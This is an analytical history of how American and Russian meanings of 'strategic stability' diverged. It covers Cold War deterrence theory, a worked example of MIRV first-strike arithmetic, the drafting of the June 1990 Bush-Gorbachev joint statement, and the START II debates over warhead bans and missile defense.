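# How US and Russian definitions of strategic stability diverged after 1990

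## What strategic stability means and how it is measured

In its strictest sense, strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear-armed states in which neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, and from the 1960s it was much of the rationale for arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments agreed on a written definition in June 1990. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Washington and Moscow still use the term "strategic stability", but they no longer mean the same thing by it. Their disagreement is partly about weapons and partly about words, and separating the two requires a few technical terms, most of which go back to a problem with bombers.

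### Forces that survive an attack

A state deters nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and it can retaliate only with whatever survives the attack. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) credits Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, with a large role in the history of this idea. In the early 1950s, he led a study of bomber bases for the US Air Force. In a war, American bombers would have moved to overseas bases within Soviet range, where they would have been parked close together and near their fuel. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers on those bases. The Soviet Union had about 120 atomic bombs in 1953. The United States had 1,169, but they would have been of little use if the bombers meant to carry them had been destroyed on the ground.

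Three terms help describe the bomber problem. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. *Survivability* is how likely a weapon or command system is to remain usable after an attack. *Counterforce* means attacking the opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. One side's counterforce capability lowers the survivability of the other side's weapons, and so its second-strike capability. The number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of second-strike capability. The American economist Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers that no attack can reach may be worth as much as 2,000 of which a tenth would survive.

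Accuracy matters for the same reason. Scientific American (1983) estimated that a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 meters of an American missile silo to destroy it. Against a city, an error of that size would hardly matter. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can kill only people is defensive in effect, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, while a weapon precise enough to destroy missiles tempts its owner to use it early. Early stability theorists therefore approved of the missile submarine, which was hard to find and carried missiles too inaccurate to hit a silo.

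### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. Schelling illustrated this with an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling then asked whether this could happen to two rational players, and assigned values to the outcomes. For each side, peace is worth 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and suffering one −0.5. Each side also faces some chance that the other will attack regardless, through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking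 0.1, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. In general, a side does better by holding back as long as the chance of an unprovoked attack is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack. Reducing the gain from striking first therefore raises this limit, from 0.5 when *h* is 0.5 to 0.9 when *h* is 0.1.

In the model, the players either attack or abstain, so fear does not build by degrees into the spiral that the burglar story suggests. The spiral appears only when Schelling adds warning systems that make mistakes. A state that grows more afraid of attack will tend to accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for an attack and retaliate. Its opponent sees this and starts to accept weaker evidence too.

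Historians question the cases behind the theory. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that Schelling's generation misread both Pearl Harbor, which followed months of American demands that all sides knew might lead to war, and July 1914, which most historians now explain by deliberate political choices, not mobilization timetables. This is a good objection to stability as a theory of why wars start. But Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, points out that Schelling never offered it as one and claimed only that when relations are already close to breaking down, for whatever reason, vulnerable weapons can cause the breakdown. Although fear of an opponent's first strike has never yet led to nuclear use, it has led states to put forces on alert, move them and build more of them, which is enough to make the concept useful.

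### Three kinds of stability

*First-strike stability* is a balance of forces in which a side that struck first would still face unacceptable retaliation. It depends on hardware: silos, warheads, submarines, interceptors and missile accuracy. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) measured it by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike.

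*Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other will. It depends on both the hardware and the people in charge, who may be exhausted, badly advised or misinformed. Acton therefore treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Cold War analysts concentrated on the hardware partly because they could quantify it, unlike panic. The term can mislead because its usage varies. *Rising Nuclear Dangers* (Berls, Ratz and Rose, 2018), for example, uses it for predictability and transparency in periods of tension.

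*Arms-race stability* is the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force. A government whose forces are vulnerable is tempted to fire early in a crisis, and over the longer term it also has a reason to build more weapons. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. By Acton's account, the news helped prompt the decision to send missiles to Cuba as a quick remedy, and the worry that Soviet forces might not survive a first strike also contributed to the long build-up that followed.

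### A worked example

Suppose each side has 100 missiles, all in silos, and one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8. Two warheads aimed at the same silo both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they destroy it with probability 0.96.

If every missile carries ten warheads, each with its own target, twenty missiles deliver 200 warheads, two for each of the opponent's 100 silos. Such missiles are said to carry MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. In the case where every missile carries one warhead, by contrast, the attacker fires all of its missiles.

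| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 |
| Silos destroyed (average) | 96 | 80 |
| Missiles left to the attacker | 80 | 0 |
| Missiles left to the victim | 4 | 20 |

The two sides have equal forces in both columns, but the incentives are opposite. With ten warheads per missile, the side that strikes first ends up with 80 missiles to the other's 4, and a side that waits risks being the one left with 4. With one warhead per missile, a full attack uses up all of the attacker's missiles. A smaller attack also leaves the attacker behind, because each missile it fires destroys only 0.8 of a missile on average.

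Counting warheads instead of missiles complicates the comparison. Four surviving missiles with ten warheads each carry 40 warheads, twice as many as survive in the single-warhead case, and 40 warheads on cities would be unacceptable by almost any standard. But the attacker with ten-warhead missiles can fire more of them, while the single-warhead attacker has none left. Firing thirty missiles in total puts three warheads on each silo and leaves the victim with about eight warheads on average. Firing forty leaves the victim with fewer than two, and the attacker still has 60 missiles in reserve.

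This kind of reasoning had reached official policy by 1983, when President Reagan's commission, led by Brent Scowcroft, recommended a small missile with one warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* explained that such a force spreads the warheads over more launchers and makes each launcher a less valuable target. The commission also warned that any treaty that counted a large Soviet missile with many warheads as equal to a small one with a single warhead would be "destabilizing in the extreme", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles*.

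Large equal forces can be harder to disarm than small ones. Schelling supposed that a side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Cheating on a treaty also brings less advantage when the permitted numbers are high. Schelling warned that the calculation was too simple to justify an arms race, but it does show that reducing weapons does not necessarily increase stability.

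Real attacks would also go less smoothly than the arithmetic suggests. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026) lists among the constraints unreliable missiles, inaccuracy, "fratricide" (one warhead's explosion disabling the next) and the possibility that the country under attack launches its missiles on warning, so that the warheads hit empty silos. Fratricide is a particular problem for the example because it means that two warheads aimed at the same silo do not succeed or fail independently. The example also leaves out submarines and mobile missiles, which any calculation with real forces has to include.

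Missile defenses can give their owner a reason to strike first even where the offensive forces alone gave none. Interceptors that could stop only a few dozen warheads would be nearly useless against a full attack by 100 missiles with ten warheads each, but they might stop most of the warheads from the few missiles that survive a first strike. The opponent, who cannot be sure how well the interceptors work, also has a reason to add warheads, which weakens arms-race stability.

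Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defenses competing with the other side's missiles generally erode first-strike stability between the United States and the Soviet Union. They thought a lower level of defense might stop an accidental launch or a third country's attack without eroding that stability, but the first phase of the defenses the United States was then planning seemed to them to exceed that level.

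### Warner's three senses

All of this belongs to one meaning of strategic stability, and people use the term for much more. In August 2011 Edward Warner, who had represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START negotiations, distinguished three senses at a symposium of US Strategic Command. In Acton's summary they run from narrowest to broadest:

1. the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces;
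2. the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
3. a regional or global security environment in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

The first is the *narrow definition*. A *broad definition* is any that adds conventional forces, political conduct, alliances or the general state of peace. One can tell which definition a government is using by what it would count as a breach of stability.

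A state can breach strategic stability in the first sense without violence. It does so as soon as it deploys ten-warhead missiles in vulnerable silos. Khrushchev's 1962 decision is evidence of another such breach, because he was responding to a fear about survivability. Neither case involves armed conflict, which a breach in the second sense requires. The Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969 breached stability in both senses. Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other, and on October 18 the Chinese defense minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack.

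Russian interference in Western elections breaches strategic stability only in the third sense, because it is clearly incompatible with harmonious relations. It does not destroy silos or blind radars, give either side a reason to fire first or build more missiles, or amount to armed conflict. In a survey by Berls and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organization, Western experts still cited it as destabilizing, even though they generally described strategic stability more narrowly than the Russian respondents did.

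Non-nuclear weapons can matter in the narrow sense. An interceptor, or a conventional missile accurate enough to destroy a silo, affects whether retaliation would succeed, and Acton counts both as proper subjects of the narrow concept. An advantage in tanks is different, though Warner's wording leaves some room for it, because a state that is losing a conventional war also has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and the first sense does not specify a motive. Acton would exclude this case with a still tighter definition. Without that definition, the test is whether a text ties conventional forces to nuclear use or lists them as a grievance in their own right.

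The two superpowers had faced this difficulty long before they agreed on a definition. In November 1958, experts from both countries and several of their allies met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of weapons inspection. According to Colby and Gerson, the Soviets also wanted to discuss the causes of tension, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference ended on December 18 without an agreement.

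## The June 1990 joint statement

On June 1, 1990, at a summit in Washington, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement of about 600 words on future negotiations over nuclear and space arms. The statement had no legal force. Most of it concerns the talks they planned to hold after finishing START, the treaty on cutting strategic weapons that their governments had been negotiating since 1982. It defines strategic stability by listing what the next agreements should achieve. One item on the list is an "appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses", which the two governments had disputed since 1983.

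### The campaign against Star Wars

The dispute began on March 23, 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, which became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Reagan contrasted the existing stability, which rested on the threat of retaliation, with "a truly lasting stability" based on defenses. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov replied that such defenses would give the United States a first-strike capability by depriving the other side of its ability to retaliate.

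Moscow had once opposed limits on missile defenses. Yuri Nazarkin, who became the chief Soviet START negotiator in 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that when an American official first suggested giving up large missile defenses, in 1964, the Soviet position was that defense was moral and offense immoral. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the START negotiations, dates the change to the end of the 1960s. A Soviet scientific committee concluded in 1967 that a national missile defense was technically impossible, and Moscow then preferred to limit everyone's defenses. This led to the ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted US and Soviet defenses against strategic ballistic missiles.

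The term "strategic stability" entered Soviet diplomacy mainly through the campaign against SDI. Until the end of 1983, Soviet negotiators usually described their aim as "equality and equal security" and mentioned stability mostly to rebut American proposals. In April 1983, a group of Soviet scientists called Reagan's plan destabilizing in an open letter in *Pravda*, and in March 1984 the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, made the same argument in a private letter to Reagan. In January 1985, the two governments agreed to open the Nuclear and Space Talks with the stated objective of "strengthening strategic stability".

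Reagan had also adopted the term late and under pressure. He did not use it when he proposed START in November 1981. By the spring of 1982, a movement to freeze nuclear arsenals was threatening his weapons program in Congress, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig advised him that a dramatic proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels". That May, Reagan proposed deep cuts in ballistic missiles, especially the largest land-based ones, to "enhance strategic stability".

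The American proposal mainly targeted the SS-18, a heavy, silo-based Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that carried ten warheads and closely resembled the destabilizing missile in the worked example above. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, while the United States kept 24 percent on ICBMs and 50 percent on submarines. A rule against land-based missiles with many warheads would therefore mostly restrict Soviet forces. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

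### Dropping the link to the ABM Treaty

At first Moscow refused to cut offensive weapons unless Washington accepted a ban on weapons in space. In May 1986 it reduced its demands, which now included a promise by both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev shortened the period to ten years but wanted research on space-based defenses confined to the laboratory. Reagan would accept ten years only if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles in that time. That would have left the United States with its advantage in bombers, and Gorbachev refused.

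They also disagreed about what would happen when the period ended. The Soviet Union wanted to negotiate a new arrangement for defenses, whereas Reagan told Gorbachev, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on one of their later meetings, that each side would then be free to choose its own course. (The Office of the Historian publishes the diplomatic records of the US State Department.)

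In December 1987 the two leaders used ambiguous wording to cover their disagreement. They instructed their negotiators to work out a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while carrying out the research, development and testing that it permitted. Moscow held that the treaty permitted work on SDI only in laboratories, while Washington held that it permitted tests in space. Nazarkin calls the formula a "lip-stick compromise" that solved nothing, because each side continued to interpret it in its own way.

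Nazarkin had thought for some time that a treaty against leaving the ABM Treaty was politically awkward and legally weak. In February 1986 he suggested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Moscow stop demanding one and instead announce that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. The Soviet side adopted the idea in September 1989, when Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. Gorbachev wrote to Bush that they should "set aside, for the time being, our conceptual argument" about whether weapons in space strengthened stability.

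Baker asked Shevardnadze whether the link was gone, and Shevardnadze assured him that it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. The Americans told allied representatives the same thing on September 25, according to a record in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989). But Shevardnadze had set the condition that both sides continue to comply with the ABM Treaty as signed in 1972. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the American negotiator Edward Rowny called this condition one of the Soviets' "typical loopholes". Nguyen (1989), in *A Potential Soviet Compromise on Ballistic Missile Defense*, reported that people had discounted the new Soviet position because of the condition. The concession let START move ahead, but only because it postponed the argument about defenses.

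### What each side traded

In February 1990, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner warned Bush that without a breakthrough in arms control, Congress would not keep paying for the rest of his strategic modernization program, including SDI. On March 20, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START volume, Bush proposed to Gorbachev that START eliminate mobile missiles with MIRVs and that the next treaty eliminate all land-based missiles with MIRVs. The proposal followed directly from stability theory, but it also exempted the missiles with MIRVs on American submarines.

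Gorbachev's government would not reopen START to limit heavy missiles further. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on May 19, at the end of a meeting in Moscow, Shevardnadze told Baker that START had already dealt with heavy missiles, and that the planned statement on future talks could mention further limits. Each side thus used the statement to pursue what it had failed to get from START. Moscow wanted limits on missile defenses, and Washington wanted to eliminate heavy and MIRVed land-based missiles.

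A companion statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) recorded the terms the two sides had already agreed on. Each would have no more than 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. The Soviet Union would cut its heavy missiles from 308 to 154 and develop no new types. It could keep its mobile ICBMs, which the Reagan administration had wanted to ban, but they could carry no more than 1,100 warheads in total.

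The rules for counting bomber weapons favored the United States. An American bomber with up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as only ten warheads, so 150 of them could carry 3,000 missiles but count as 1,500 warheads toward the limit of 6,000. A Soviet bomber with up to 12 of these missiles counted as eight warheads, and Moscow could have 210 such bombers on those terms. A bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Nazarkin considers that rule the biggest Soviet concession of the negotiations.

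Sea-launched cruise missiles stayed outside the treaty. Each side would only declare its planned deployments of long-range nuclear ones, which could not exceed 880. Future non-nuclear cruise missiles launched from aircraft did not count against the limits as long as the other side could tell them apart from nuclear ones. This exemption mattered to the Americans. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Baker wrote to Shevardnadze that Washington could not "permit START to limit our conventional capabilities".

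### The drafting

In mid-May, Seitz circulated an American text, *Draft U.S.-Soviet Summit Joint Statement* (1990), with a placeholder for the section on follow-on talks. On May 28, four days before the two presidents issued the statement on future talks, the State Department's *Press Fact Sheets for the Summit* (1990) still listed it among the texts that the two sides had not fully negotiated.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a drafting session shortly before the summit is the best evidence of what the two sides were arguing about. Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew led the American team, and the veteran diplomat Viktor Karpov led the Soviet one.

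The Americans had wanted the future talks to cover "a cooperative transition to a proper balance" between offensive and defensive arms. The word "transition" implied moving from the existing arrangement toward one with more defenses, and the Soviet side would not accept it. Bartholomew's team offered to drop the phrase. They had also replaced "a proper balance" in the opening paragraph with "an appropriate relationship", which Richard Burt, the chief American START negotiator, described as a concession. Bartholomew told Karpov, "We disagree on what that offense/defense relationship should be," and saw this disagreement as the reason to keep talking.

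Karpov then asked that talks on defense pause whenever talks on offense paused. He argued that the two governments had agreed in 1985 to treat all these weapons as interrelated, so both sets of negotiations should have the same status. Bartholomew feared that the defense talks would stop as soon as START was finished. He proposed "cooperative transition" again, and Karpov replied, "You know we cannot accept that."

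Bartholomew and Karpov also disagreed about missiles. Bartholomew wanted the statement to make eliminating land-based MIRVs a goal. Karpov agreed that both sides should put fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle but refused to decide in advance what would happen to Soviet heavy missiles. He asked why the Americans ignored their own Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that was mobile and very accurate. By the end of the session, they were discussing whether to issue a statement at all.

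The final text shows how they got out of this.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Text of June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for offense and defense | "Cooperative transition" to "a proper balance" | Discuss the relationship, with no stated destination | "An appropriate relationship" |
| Talks on defense after START | Continue without interruption | Keep in step with talks on offense | Continue "without delay" |
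| Heavy and MIRVed land-based missiles | Eliminate, mobile MIRVs first | Discuss, without prejudging the result | "Measures related to the question of" these missiles |
| Where to reduce warheads per vehicle | Ballistic missiles, land-based ones first | All strategic delivery vehicles | "Strategic delivery vehicles as a whole" |
| Example of a highly survivable weapon | Submarine missiles | Mobile ICBMs | None |

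The American position on timing largely prevailed. Negotiations on defense would continue, while those on offense would restart with consultations. Karpov got his neutral wording on missiles, but the text singles out heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs and omits Trident II, as the Americans wanted. Elsewhere, the drafters reached agreement by removing the disputed words.

### The text, clause by clause

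The statement, as published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), opens with the purpose of the new talks. They were to make war less likely, nuclear war above all, and to agree on further "stabilizing reductions" that would secure strategic stability and make each side's forces more open and predictable. It contains no sentence of the form "strategic stability is". The definition has to come from the next sentence, which sets out what the agreements should do:

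- "improve survivability";
- "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike"; and
- establish the "appropriate relationship" between offenses and defenses.

A later paragraph repeats the aim of removing first-strike incentives and adds that the sides are to reduce "the concentration of warheads on strategic delivery vehicles" and give priority to highly survivable systems.

Most of this matches the narrow definition, and the criteria on warheads and survivability follow the reasoning in the worked example above. Although the aim of reducing the risk of war goes beyond nuclear weapons, all the criteria concern strategic forces. They do not mention conventional armies, alliances or political conduct. Because they do include missile defense, the Russian government did not have to broaden the 1990 definition when it later insisted that defenses affect strategic stability.

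The statement is more detailed on the negotiations. The two sides would complete START in 1990, hold consultations after signing it and then begin new talks "at the earliest practical date". In those talks, each side could raise any issue concerning "any strategic offensive arms". They would continue their negotiations on "ABM and space" within the existing Geneva framework. They would also discuss the relationship between offensive and defensive arms, "taking into account" reductions in offensive arms and the development of new technologies.

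Under the only provision with a fixed schedule, each side would tell the other at the start of each calendar year, for as long as START lasted, how it planned to change the numbers of its strategic offensive arms by the end of it. This serves arms-race stability, since a government that knows its rival's plans has less need to prepare for the worst. The sides also promised further measures against nuclear war caused by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough", and called on other states to help reduce the risk, particularly by preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

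Several omissions matter as much as the criteria. The statement does not describe the appropriate relationship between offense and defense, and it sets no limit on the number of interceptors. It also does not name the ABM Treaty, even though Soviet negotiators had spent years insisting on compliance with it as signed in 1972.

The statement is less clear about conventional weapons. It never mentions them, but its phrase "any strategic offensive arms" could include long-range conventional missiles. According to Cameron, Gorbachev's advisers hoped to use the next talks to limit the counterforce capabilities of advanced conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. They could have cited this phrase, though the Americans could have replied that the criteria refer to a *nuclear* first strike.

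### Two readings of the defense clause

Each government could read the phrase "appropriate relationship" as supporting its own policy. For Washington, it meant more defenses. If the two sides cut their missiles while interceptors improved, defenses could take over part of the missiles' role in deterrence, and the statement's references to reductions and new technologies seem to point that way. *The Defense and Space Talks*, a paper Spring wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation in August 1990, described the negotiations as being about allowing both sides to deploy strategic defenses.

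Moscow could take the same words to mean that defenses must stay limited. A country with fewer missiles can lose fewer of them before an opponent's interceptors are able to stop the rest, so cuts in offensive weapons are safe only if defenses do not grow. On this reading, the ABM Treaty already set the appropriate relationship between offense and defense, and the new technologies that the negotiators had to take into account threatened it.

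The talks that followed did nothing to reconcile these readings. Nazarkin remembers that the Americans sent about 20 people to the group on defense and space, while the Soviet side sent three because Moscow saw no need for more. He calls the discussion "absolutely futile". The record of each meeting repeated the last, with arguments for a broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty and then against it.

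The dispute could still have damaged START. In October 1990, *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* (Burt 1990) warned Baker against asking Moscow to agree explicitly that the United States could test weapons in orbit. Burt called this "reverse linkage" because it would make START depend on Soviet acceptance of the American interpretation of the ABM Treaty. START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed on July 31, 1991, contained no new limits on defenses. The Soviet Union added a unilateral statement that it could treat an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START.

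The two presidents had also given the 1990 statement different weight. At their closing news conference, Gorbachev included it among the most important results of the summit. Bush's opening remarks referred to a "political push" for the negotiations on strategic forces but did not mention the statement (*Joint News Conference of President Bush and President Mikhail Gorbachev*, American Presidency Project, 1990). This is slight evidence, but it fits their interests. Gorbachev had given up the formal link between START and missile defense, and the statement was his best written assurance that the subject remained open.

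### Agreement or cover?

The case that the two governments really agreed is strongest for offensive weapons. When Burt proposed adding to the START statement that the reductions would make a first strike "less plausible", Karpov said "OK". Karpov defended mobile missiles by arguing that mobility guarantees survivability and so contributes to stability, an argument familiar to American theorists. He and Bartholomew shared a standard and disagreed about which weapons met it.

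Soviet specialists also had their own reasons to accept that standard. Cameron finds that experts in the Soviet foreign ministry considered their country's silo-based missiles with many warheads vulnerable and therefore destabilizing. They supported concessions in START partly because these would push the armed forces toward mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Dvorkin, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, also describes START as moving both countries toward weapons that were harder to destroy. In January 1993 the US and Russian presidents signed START II, which applied the criterion on warhead concentration by banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

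Cameron nevertheless concludes the opposite, that strategic stability was "rhetorical window dressing" that each government used to promote aims it already had, and that the American version won because the United States could hold out longer. Of the five main disagreements of 1985, only the one over mobile missiles ended close to the Soviet position. By an internal Soviet estimate, START's counting rules would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400, despite the nominal limit of 6,000. Gorbachev knew the exchange was uneven and complained to Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". According to Cameron, Gorbachev accepted it because he thought small advantages were meaningless between countries that could destroy each other, and because the Soviet economy needed relief from military spending.

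The evidence about mobile missiles is the most damaging to the American side. Reagan administration officials admitted among themselves that these missiles were potentially much more survivable than missiles in silos, and so in theory stabilizing. But they still saw the survivability of Soviet mobile missiles as a problem, because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them.

Evidence about who gained does not settle whether the two sides agreed, since both governments could believe that vulnerable missiles with many warheads were dangerous and still bargain hard over whose missiles to cut first. They agreed in principle on removing first-strike incentives, on survivability and on fewer warheads per vehicle, though each side applied these principles selectively. The drafting record shows much more clearly that they disagreed on defense. Bartholomew said so openly, and the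 final text commits the two governments to little more than discussing the disagreement.

At the Moscow summit of July 1991, Gorbachev proposed to Bush "a new concept of strategic stability" that went beyond weapons to include the political and economic stability of Europe, joint policy in southern Africa and a common approach to India and China. The two men had issued the joint statement only 13 months earlier. Bush responded to the points one by one but did not take up the concept. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American worries about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal took priority over such ideas.

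## Applying the agreed definition, 1992 to 2000

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia took its place in the negotiations. Within thirteen months, the United States and Russia had applied one of the 1990 criteria, fewer warheads on each missile, by agreeing to ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead. They spent the rest of the decade arguing about missile defense, which the 1990 text had left unresolved.

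### A ban on land-based MIRVs

In January 1992, Bush proposed banning all land-based missiles with MIRVs, limiting each side to 4,700 warheads and cutting American submarine warheads by a third. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), Russian President Boris Yeltsin accepted the ban in principle but considered the offer unfair because it fell mainly on the land-based missiles on which Russia relied and left the United States ahead in bombers and submarines. The United States then agreed to deeper cuts in submarine warheads, and in June the two presidents announced a deal under which each country would choose its own total between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. In *Remarks With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia Announcing Strategic Arms Reductions* (1992), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Yeltsin called the deal a departure from the "ominous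 parity" that had left half of Russia's population in poverty.

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on January 3, 1993. The preamble in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (1993) gives the aim as "to enhance strategic stability and predictability". The treaty required each side, by January 2003, to have no more than 3,500 warheads in total, no more than 1,750 on submarines, and no heavy ICBMs or ICBMs with MIRVs. It counted each bomber as the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped to carry, which ended the discount that had favored the United States in START.

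General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the ban to the Senate with an argument familiar from 1960s stability theory. He said MIRVed missiles in silos had given both sides a "much greater incentive to shoot first during a crisis". Under START II, an attack with two warheads on each of the 500 American silos would use up 1,000 of Russia's roughly 3,300 warheads and destroy at most 500 American warheads.

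The Senate Foreign Relations Committee assumed that about 10 percent of the warheads in silos, 65 percent of those on Trident submarines and 30 percent of those on bombers would survive a first strike. On these assumptions, the surviving share of the American force would rise from 37 percent before START to 44 percent under START II. At the same rates, the number of surviving warheads would fall from about 4,090 for the American force of December 1994 to 1,520 for the START II force. Russia's force would shrink as well, which made the argument about defenses more important.

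### The price for each side

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, estimated what the treaty would do to the two forces. The Senate committee printed these figures for warheads:

| | US, December 1994 | US, START II | Russia, December 1994 | Russia, START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 2,499 | 500 | 6,078 | 805 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,648 | 1,680 | 2,560 | 1,712 |
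| Bombers | 4,884 | 1,260 | 1,784 | 744 |
| Total | 11,031 | 3,440 | 10,422 | 3,261 |

The totals would be nearly equal, but Russia would have to rebuild its force to reach them. Land-based missiles carried 58 percent of its warheads in 1994 and would carry 25 percent under the treaty. The United States would give up the ten-warhead Peacekeeper but could mostly keep its other missiles and remove warheads from them. The White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) explained that the United States could reduce the Minuteman III to one warhead and keep all 18 Trident submarines by loading four warheads on each of their missiles instead of eight.

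Russia had less use for this method, known as downloading, because the treaty generally let a country remove no more than four warheads from a missile, and most Russian MIRVed ICBMs carried ten. In December 1992 Washington made two concessions to reduce the cost to Russia. Russia could keep 105 of its 170 SS-19 missiles by removing five warheads from each, and it could put small single-warhead missiles into 90 of its SS-18 silos. It would first have to pour five meters of concrete into the bottom of each silo and install a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18 to fit through.

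The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* reports the main complaints of critics in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. The ban covered the weapons at the core of Russia's force but exempted the submarine missiles at the core of America's. The United States could also store some 2,000 warheads removed from its missiles and put them back if the treaty collapsed. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defense committee, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted level, which would cost $40 billion to $50 billion. Without them, its force might shrink to about 1,500 warheads.

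Yeltsin's officials replied that Russia's force was shrinking anyway, because the country could not afford to replace its old missiles, and that only a treaty would oblige the United States to make reductions too. Vladimir Lukin, the chairman of the international affairs committee, warned that without START II the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads. The government had earlier welcomed the end of "ominous parity", but it now recommended the treaty as the only way to preserve parity.

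Most of these objections concern equality and money, and an unequal treaty can still reduce the incentive to strike first. One objection, however, concerned the agreed definition. Several deputies argued that MIRVs were the cheapest way to overwhelm a missile defense, so if the United States built one, Russia would need the missiles it had agreed to scrap as destabilizing. Two of the 1990 criteria, fewer warheads per missile and an appropriate relationship between offense and defense, were compatible only as long as defenses stayed small.

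### The Global Protection System

For a few months in 1992, it looked as if the two governments might build missile defenses together. Bush had already scaled SDI down to a system against accidental or limited attacks, and Gorbachev had agreed in October 1991 to discuss it. In January 1992, Yeltsin went further and proposed to the UN Security Council a global defense that would combine SDI with Russian technology, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System*.

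On June 17, 1992, Bush and Yeltsin issued the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). They agreed to develop the concept "without delay" and set up a high-level group to explore a shared early-warning center, joint work on defense technology and a legal basis for cooperation, including "possible changes to existing treaties". The ABM Treaty was the obvious candidate for such changes. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, interprets this as a sign that Russia was willing to negotiate amendments, though Russian officials would not admit it.

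The group met in September 1992 to discuss an American proposal that would have removed most of the ABM Treaty's limits and allowed defenses in space after ten years. According to Podvig, the proposal contained no cooperative measures. President Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, had little interest in strategic defense and let the talks lapse. Strobe Talbott, who managed Clinton's policy toward Russia, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business* that the Russians had regarded the talks "largely as a sop to Bush" and were glad to drop the subject.

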